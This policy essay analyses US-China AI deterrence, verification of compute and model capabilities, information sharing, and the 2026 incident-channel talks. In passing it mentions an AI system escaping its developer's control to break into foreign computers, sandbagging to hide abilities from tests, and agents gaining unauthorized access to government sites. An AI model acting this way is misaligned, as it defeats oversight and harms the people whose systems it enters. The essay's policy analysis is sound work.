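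In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney describes a threat of cyberattacks on foreign data centers and, if necessary, physical strikes on the chips and energy supplies used to train frontier AI. For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see each other's progress, recognize when to act, and do real damage without starting a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics of MAIM that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever analysts recommended, so the task is to make those threats as stable as possible. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to MAIM mainly because it sounds reckless. But the threats would still be unsafe, even if described as deterrence, if states can't see progress, recognize a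 threshold or control escalation.

### Progress and thresholds

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Satellites can locate data centers but can't show what the chips inside are doing, and outsiders can test only the models that a company has released.

In partial reply, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making progress more visible by giving rivals some view into each other's data centers. Spies might find out the rest. Brundage cites RAND research which found that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out the best state hackers. He means this as a warning about theft, but a hacker who can steal a model can also find out how good it is. However, the target would have no way of knowing that an agency had broken in only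 to look, so the break-in might cause the alarm it was meant to prevent.

Even a state that can monitor its rival very well needs to know what to look for. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that deterrence requires the state making the threat to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it. MIRI finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet these conditions. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes a similar point by comparing MAIM with MAD, which has an obvious red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

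*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to setting a red line at the point where AI systems carry out AI research on their own and set off an intelligence explosion. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so this may not happen on any particular day. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and to arrive in some fields well before others. If he is right, no single step would justify an attack or give the leader absolute dominance, which undermines both MAIM and the fear of a rival's dominance that motivates it.

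If progress were sudden, the threshold would be easier to recognize, but a rival would have little time to act on it. Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably prevent the strike. The attacker therefore has to wait until it is reasonably sure but act before it is too late, and there may be no time between the two.

A vague red line might keep a rival further away than a precise one because, as Mueller observes, a state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it. But vagueness works only if the rival can tell roughly where the danger begins. If two governments had no shared idea of the threshold, each would have to guess what the other would tolerate, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

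### Sabotage and retaliation

Mazarr also thinks MAIM's basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a state wouldn't need to destroy its rival's entire AI industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes both physical attacks and covert operations that spoil training runs, and spoiling one crucial run might be enough.

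Sabotage may not delay a rival for long. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. An attacker six months behind in AI would have to delay the leader by six months just to catch up, and the leader would still have its researchers and most of what they had learned, and would be watching for another attack.

Mueller notes that a state that expects to stay anonymous is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, but that an attack subtle enough to hide may achieve less. A missile strike could do far more damage, but anyone who launched one against American AI facilities would be identified.

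Retaliating in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it may be glad to see both countries' AI industries damaged, or as Mueller puts it, to trade its rook for an opponent's queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI, which could turn a contest of sabotage into a war. Secret attacks are also dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, a state might enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances.

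Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce these dangers by stating in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both measures would probably help limit retaliation. But they would also reduce the expected harm from an attack, and a government that knows this needs less certainty before launching one.

The proposal also depends on data centers remaining vulnerable. Mueller thinks this would be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own a large and partly duplicated system. These companies have a strong incentive to protect their investments, as the developers of the Abu Dhabi campus are now doing by splitting it up. It is also unclear why a government would leave its most valuable industry exposed to reassure a rival it distrusts.

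Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. The comparison is a little unfair, since MAIM is meant to stop a rival's project, not to win a war. But unlike a state with a secure nuclear arsenal, a state that believes its sabotage will work only before some uncertain deadline has a reason to hurry.

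### Speed, ambiguity and what the winner would gain

Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree in the RAND volume about what would make such an attack likely. Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, confusing period before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's abilities. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. She would rather see AGI arrive quickly and in the open, with governments able to follow test results and computing power. Brundage thinks a fast arrival is the danger, because he expects rushed companies to neglect safety and security, and frightened governments to feel they must strike first even on incomplete information.

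Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, a forecast that gives little reason to want AI to go faster.

Whether a short transition is safer depends on how much the faster pace would raise the monthly risk of a serious false alarm, which nobody knows. On a rough calculation, if the risk is 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one serious false alarm is 45 percent over five years but only 11 percent over one year, which supports Kreps's preference for a short transition. But if the faster pace raised the monthly risk to 5 percent, the chance over one year would be 46 percent, and the short transition would be no safer.

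The openness Kreps describes would reduce the ignorance that leads states to attack rivals they wrongly suspect. It would do less to prevent attacks timed to a rival's progress, and might encourage them, because an official who could follow the rival's test results from month to month would have a better idea of when to attack.

James Fearon's essay argues that AGI would not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which bears on whether an attack would be worth it. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time, with no chance to rehearse. A perfect defense would be even harder, since the rival could use decoys, unpredictable missiles or bombs smuggled in by sea. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

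If Fearon is right, the bargaining example above exaggerates how helpless a nuclear-armed follower would be, and Washington and Beijing both have less to fear from losing the AI race than they may think. He accepts that each side's fear that the other is about to strike first could still be dangerous in a crisis. His argument also applies better to invasion and coercion than to loss of control. A nuclear arsenal would not protect China from an American AI system that nobody could stop, so a government that took that possibility seriously would still have a motive for sabotage.

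Mueller replies to all such arguments that leaders act on what they believe. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is nervous. He admits that the American government would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and are heard much more on the subject than the government is.

### Preparing to intervene, or to withstand an attack

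*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, divides the US–China contest into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; then one is on the cusp of it, then one has it, and finally both do. The case for a preventive attack seems strongest when one country is on the cusp, since the other still has a chance to stop it. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single, observable moment.

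CNAS recommends that the United States find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. It also calls for a planning exercise in which officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI program, and for preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. At the same time, it wants Washington to set up diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing.

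An exercise of this kind could usefully show how little officials would know when they had to decide, and might persuade them to drop the idea. But anyone in Beijing who reads the recommendations together will see a plan to watch Chinese AI for certain thresholds and a plan to act when it reaches them. China would then have reason to treat even harmless American monitoring as a search for targets. CNAS does give some reason for patience, since it expects that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

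Other analysts at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, likewise relies on dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure. He also proposes formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, though he thinks there is too little trust for promises to be enough by themselves.

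Hiding and dispersing data centers would make them harder to monitor. This is in some tension with Mazarr's plan because he also wants the United States to know as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and China would presumably hide its own data centers for the same reasons. Hardening and backup capacity don't have this drawback, because a rival can see them and still find them difficult to destroy.

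A rival's resilience to attack makes monitoring safer because a single alarm is less likely to justify attacking. In the false-alarm example, a government that could prevent a loss of ten times the cost of attacking would attack after every alarm. If its rival's defenses doubled the cost of an attack and halved its chance of success, an attack would prevent, on average, a loss of only two and a half times its cost. Attacking after a single alarm would no longer be worthwhile, so the 95 needless attacks would not happen, even though the warning system was no more accurate.

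## What great powers could tell each other, and what it would be worth

Hardening a data center gives a frightened rival less reason to attack, but it doesn't reduce the rival's fear. Governments could relieve some of that fear by telling each other about their AI. They might share anything from news of an accident, which reveals very little, to the abilities of unreleased models, which would reveal much more.

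| What a government could share | Danger it would mainly reduce | What it would give away | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Mistaking an accident for an attack | What went wrong, and roughly what the system could do | Compare it with the damage |
| Testing methods | Overlooking a dangerous ability | Which abilities worry the sender | Run the tests on its own models |
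| Safety techniques | Loss of control | Some knowledge that also makes AI more useful | Try them out |
| Computing capacity | Exaggerated fears, hidden programs | The size and location of possible targets | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| Internal capability levels | A secret lead, a broken promise to slow down | How far ahead or behind the sender is | Tests inside the laboratories |

### Notice of incidents

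If an AI system escapes its developer's control and breaks into foreign computers, the victims may think a state has attacked them. A quick explanation from the developer's government could prevent retaliation. The explanation would reveal little, since the victims can already see the damage.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how this can work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The next year the two governments set up a direct link, which carried text because speech is easier to misunderstand. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Moscow couldn't verify this from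 the message alone, but Soviet ships in the area could watch where the aircraft went.

In 1971 the two countries also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Governments are less forthcoming about accidents that embarrass them. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing for two days, and by then a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. An AI accident inside a laboratory may leave nothing for other countries to detect. An incident channel would therefore work best for accidents that have already harmed foreigners and worst for near misses, although other developers could learn a lot from those.

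### Testing methods

A government that receives a testing method can run it on its own models, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. Common tests would also settle some disagreements about who is ahead, such as the one between DeepSeek and CAISI.

A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen shows which steps are hardest. Developers can also train a model to pass a test if they know the questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, lists "secret test content" on transparent infrastructure among the best practices for verification. Governments could likewise explain how they build and score a test while keeping the questions secret.

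### Safety techniques

In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear warhead from detonating unless someone enters a code. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech in December 1962, hoping Moscow would copy the idea. A Soviet lock would protect Americans from an unauthorized Soviet launch, and knowing that such locks existed would not help anyone build a bomb or defeat an American lock. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

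AI safety techniques are harder to separate from the technology they protect. Training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to do harm but also much more useful. A technique that makes an AI agent follow orders reliably would improve a military agent too.

A leak of this kind can stop a government from sharing even when sharing would make everyone safer. Suppose the leader in a race has a 70 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of disaster if it wins. Its rival has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent risk of disaster if it wins. The total risk is 19 percent. The leader could share a technique that halves the rival's risk but raises the rival's chance of winning to 40 percent. The total risk would fall to 14 percent, but the leader's chance of winning would fall to 60 percent. Under the payoffs in Armstrong's model, the leader would share only if enmity (η)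 were below about 0.36. If the technique didn't help the rival win, the leader would gain by sharing it at any level of enmity below the maximum.

Sharing safety techniques could also backfire by encouraging both sides to use AI they would otherwise have left alone. Suppose a new kind of system carries a 30 percent risk of disaster, and a safety technique would cut that to 10 percent. If both governments were going to deploy the system anyway, the technique would make them safer. But if they were holding back because 30 percent was too high, it might persuade them to deploy, which would raise the actual risk from zero to 10 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation and finds that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Techniques for systems already in use are therefore safer to share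 than techniques that would make a dangerous new system seem acceptable.

The results on "safety sharing" in the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues concern races in which the loser's precautions also count toward total safety, so each side keeps less of the benefit of its own care. The paper compares this to air pollution. Since 1985 countries have cut sulfur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides, because more of the benefit of cutting sulfur stays within the country. These results don't settle whether sharing safety knowledge helps, and they don't show that it is dangerous. If anything, they strengthen the case for sharing it, because states tempted to take too little care are likely to take more if care becomes easier.

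A leader might also trade knowledge for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up the most dangerous technology. Money wouldn't work as well, because a leader far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word, so the deal can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

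Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build a bomb and only nine have, though critics think the civilian help also spread some weapons knowledge. A similar offer might appeal to Beijing if, as Chan told Congress, it mainly wants AI for factories, hospitals and public services. But when the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if one side's lead is neither too large nor too small, and nobody knows whether a lead of a few months falls within that range.

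### Why inspections are rare

A government that wants to prove how much computing power it has, or what its laboratories have built, has to let outsiders inspect. States have seldom agreed to this. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't fully explain their reluctance, because a state can admit inspectors to show that it isn't cheating. But inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an enemy, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

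In their model, one state monitors another that might arm in secret. In each round, the second state can pay a cost k to try to arm, and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. The deal saves the two states S compared with conflict, and new weapons would improve the second state's position by G. With δ as the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round, the second state keeps its promise if

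δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most it could lose if caught, and the right side is its expected gain from arming.

Suppose the two states dispute something worth 100, and war would leave the monitoring state with 50 and the other state with 40, so a deal saves 10. An attempt to arm costs the other state 1 and succeeds one time in five, and success would raise its payoff from war from 40 to 80. If δ is 0.99, the monitoring state has to detect at least 62 percent of failed attempts. If satellites and spies detect only 30 percent, the deal needs inspections.

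Inspections must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack. In this example, a deal is possible only if its payoff from war, initially 50, rises to no more than about 53. Inspectors who detected 70 percent of attempts would be thorough enough. But if they also learned of weaknesses in the other side's defenses that raised the payoff to 56, the other side would refuse to admit them. If less revealing inspections would miss too many attempts, no deal is possible.

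Without the trade-off, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitoring state would lose nothing by agreeing. It would see any cheating at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weakness. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had stopped its weapons programs, because it believed Washington would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This suggests that Saddam had a reason to obstruct them besides wanting to keep Iran afraid. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

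Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians fight over inspections mainly because the trade-off is real. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. An article in War on the Rocks finds that states can agree on arms control even when relations are tense, so a bad relationship between Washington and Beijing doesn't rule out a deal.

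The trade-off is mildest for things that are large, slow to build, unlike anything civilian, and kept in places that hold few other secrets. Warships fit this description well, unlike cyber weapons. A data center is like a warship in being big and easy to count, but the software running inside it is more like a cyber weapon.

### Counting chips

Governments can learn a good deal about a rival's computing capacity without entering a building, provided the rival doesn't hide it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites checking compliance with their new arms control agreements, and not to deliberately conceal what the satellites needed to see. This let each side count the other's missile launchers without inspectors. A similar rule for AI could forbid disguising a data center's cooling equipment. It would reveal little that satellites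 don't already show, but it would limit governments' ability to protect data centers by hiding them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A hidden site of that size would need about nine years to do what the largest American site can do in a month. But 110 such sites working together could match the largest site if they lost little efficiency by splitting the work. Harack and colleagues assume the loss would be small, so that their proposals would still work if it were.

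Sales records can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI has located the data centers that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. It has also traced almost 80 percent of the chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

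New chips are easier to track than old ones. A few companies make nearly all the world's most advanced chips, the fast memory those chips need and the machines that print them, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. But their argument relies mainly on suppliers outside China, and China now makes many of its own AI chips. A tracking system that left out Huawei's suppliers would miss much of what Washington most wants to know, and including them would require Beijing's consent.

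The Open Skies Treaty shows how monitoring that depends on consent can fail. Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, and Khrushchev rejected them as spying. NATO and former Soviet bloc countries signed the treaty in 1992. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, with cameras that the other side could examine, and every member could obtain the pictures. Russia later restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. The United States objected to these limits and to Russian photographs of American infrastructure, and it left in 2020. Russia left the following year. The shared pictures were most valuable to countries without good satellites, so Washington had less to lose by leaving than its allies did. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, since Washington can already test China's open models without permission.

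### What a data center could prove

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research lists three things governments would need to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do.

The simplest checks concern the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, much as inspectors watched the gates of missile factories under the START treaty. Cameras inside would show whether anyone was adding, removing or altering chips. Scher and Thiergart think this monitoring could be ready in under two years.

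Electricity use can show that a site's chips are busy, but it is a poor guide to how much they are computing if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. Measuring data traffic between chips might help reveal a large training run, because chips training a model together must constantly exchange results.

Inspectors could learn more from secure records on the chips. In a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model they were training. The owner would later hand over an account of the training run, and an inspector would rerun small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. The inspector could check just a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of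 them. This works only if owners can't tamper with the records, and many older chips lack the necessary security. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether measurements made outside the chip could cover every such case.

Harack and colleagues assess what governments could verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years' work? |
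|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

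Their scheme for regulating data centers is meant to avoid the transparency–security trade-off. Governments would install devices in each data center used only to collect evidence for verification. They would also set up a data center that both sides had checked and trusted. It would examine the evidence in a form that kept the details private, and would ideally reveal only whether the owner had followed the rules. Inspectors would learn nothing about how a company trains its models, and the company couldn't fake the result. Neither the devices nor the trusted data center exists yet on the scale required.

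These methods protect software secrets better than physical ones. People who install devices in a data center learn its layout, power supply and weak points, which would help a saboteur. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from other sensitive sites where possible, which would expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors. This separation wouldn't help if the military used the same chips as the public.

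Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less threatening in countries with a free press and privately owned facilities, which suggests that China would find them harder to accept than the United States would. But American companies have more to lose from theft by inspectors, because they keep their best models secret. So both countries could refuse the same inspection, for different reasons.

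### Capability levels inside the laboratories

The most revealing thing a government could share is how good its laboratories' unreleased models are. Regular reports would make it harder to build a secret lead, the main threat to restraint in the model of pacing with hidden capabilities. But close rivals would also learn from these reports that they are close, which may tempt them to cut back on safety.

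Tests can prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. A model might perform badly because the tester asked in the wrong way, or because its developer trained it to hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. Whoever is ahead can therefore prove it fairly easily, but a laboratory that has stopped short of a dangerous threshold will struggle to prove that it stopped.

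The weaker side may also want to hide its weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race if it had credibly revealed its capabilities in the 1950s. But it would have had to admit that Khrushchev's boasts were false and that it had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. A Chinese laboratory that depends on investors might be just as reluctant to disclose poor results.

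Governments could reveal less by agreeing on a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a month of AI research without help, and reporting only whether a model had passed it. A yes or no would give a rival little idea of the exact gap in capabilities, though a yes could still cause alarm.

### False reassurance and deception

Disclosure could make a government complacent. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to protect the arms control process by hesitating to call out violations and by keeping to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, an AI agreement might slow American labs while a secret Chinese project continued.

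Governments can also make the opposite mistake and disregard reassuring inspection results, as Washington did with Iraq. Neither error justifies forgoing inspections, but the danger of complacency is a reason to settle in advance how each side will respond to a violation. Harack and colleagues also recommend introducing agreements gradually. A country that has given up only a little can leave more easily if it catches its rival cheating.

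Deliberate lies are a more basic problem. A government with a secret project will say that it has none, and so will a government that has none, so the statement alone is worthless. Disclosure helps only if a false statement would hurt the liar or be hard to keep up. A government that lies about how many chips it has must make the number agree with factory output, electricity use, satellite images and what employees say. If three independent checks would each expose a lie half the time, together they would expose it seven times out of eight. A liar can weaken this protection by defeating several checks at once, for example by moving chips to a site that none of them covers.

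### The 2026 calls for pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in an essay for AI companies to pace the frontier so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. Verification could add to those companies' advantage if only large companies could afford the equipment.

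The news agency ANI described Amodei's essay as proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could tell Americans whether their own companies were holding back. But Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators American companies had let in, unless it could check their work or send some of its own.

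The letter asks for tools before a treaty, which is sensible because many of those tools don't exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post supporting the letter, argues that verification would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. That is true only if each country would slow down once it was sure the other was doing the same.

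*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* helps show when verification would be valuable. It compares racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, to pausing. If both countries fear catastrophe enough, they pause anyway. If they fear it too little, the stable outcome is a race. Sometimes the leader wants to pause but the follower sees a chance to overtake it, and verification would only confirm the leader's suspicions. Verification is most valuable in the remaining case, when each country prefers to pause if the other does and to race if it doesn't. According to the paper, there is only limited room for a moratorium at present, but growing concern about losing control of AI is creating more.

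Timing is another difficulty, because verifying rules about what data centers compute may take years of preparation, while Amodei and the letter's signatories are worried about AI that companies are building now. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make promises about AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Either government could start building these tools before reaching an agreement and invite the other to look for flaws in them.

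A complete pause would be easier to verify than a slowdown. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting a data center's power as the reliable last resort, because inspectors can confirm that chips without electricity aren't training anything. At the largest sites, satellites might even show that the cooling fans had stopped. A slowdown would let the chips keep running, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, and they still lack the tools to do that. Governments might therefore be able to verify a short shutdown of the largest data centers years before they could verify a slowdown, but a shutdown would also cut off everyone who uses them for ordinary work.

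## What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other

By November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the United States also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models. Neither had offered to disclose its computing power or what its unreleased models could do. Reaching this point took two and a half years, and most of what they agreed is set out in only a sentence or two of a government statement.

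### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, and the two leaders authorized talks between officials. A large American delegation went to the talks in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

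Americans who worked on the talks disagree about why they stalled. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials really found loss of control abstract, because it had little to do with how they expected China to use AI. He adds that they naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap." Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. Neither account comes from a Chinese participant, and both may be partly right. Beijing had an obvious reason to be suspicious, since Washington was asking to discuss restraint 19 months after banning sales of the best AI chips to China.

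When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they did reach an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, though accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times says they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao describes a principle that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control. The White House's account at the time is closer to Sun's, referring to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters because a state could let AI spot incoming missiles or relay orders and still leave that decision to a person. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and would prefer that the two countries examine such systems step by step and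 agree on red lines.

The Lima statement didn't require either side to reveal anything, and neither can check whether the other is keeping to it. Sullivan nonetheless urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. He says the administration didn't seem particularly interested.

### From Mythos to the September agreement

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed that in the spring of 2026. Officials and industry experts saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, financial institutions and health systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Beijing may have been more receptive because this danger was much more concrete than the one American officials had described in Geneva.

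At the May summit the two presidents agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. On 20 September in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject that had taken over the Geneva talks.

Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House a few days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese version, summarized in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), has the same elements but calls the technology artificial intelligence. The White House says both leaders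 agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence."

The wording could affect what the channel covers. If an ordinary AI program shut down a power grid, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an official who didn't want to report it could argue that no superintelligence was involved.

The two governments differ more deeply over what the dialogue might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." On 28 September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Both governments can support an incident channel without giving up these positions.

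The September agreement did not create a working channel. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a future American proposal. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides had yet to settle the details.

### Bessent's account and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in a New York speech on 10 November. According to the official text cited in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he said each country would be able to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for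 testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

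The next day Bessent announced a further agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second wording might allow a drone to choose its own target, which the first might forbid.

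The dialogue's next round was a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave its date as 27 November. Caixin's essay, published on 24 November, said the round was scheduled for that month and suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is not established whether the round took place or what it produced.

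### What an incident channel needs

Governments can only share incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Existing rules were not designed for this. A law that California passed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but defines them so narrowly that a break-in that injured nobody might not count. Chinese cybersecurity rules require reports within hours, but mainly from organizations that suffer an incident, not from a developer whose AI causes one elsewhere.

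The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices. OpenAI's agents alone got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites in 2026, and similar reports about other laboratories followed. If every such case led to an urgent message, recipients might stop treating the messages as urgent. Under Chan's threshold, years might pass without a notice, and nobody would know whether the channel worked. Regular test messages, which Washington and Moscow have long sent over their hotline, would help the two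 governments check.

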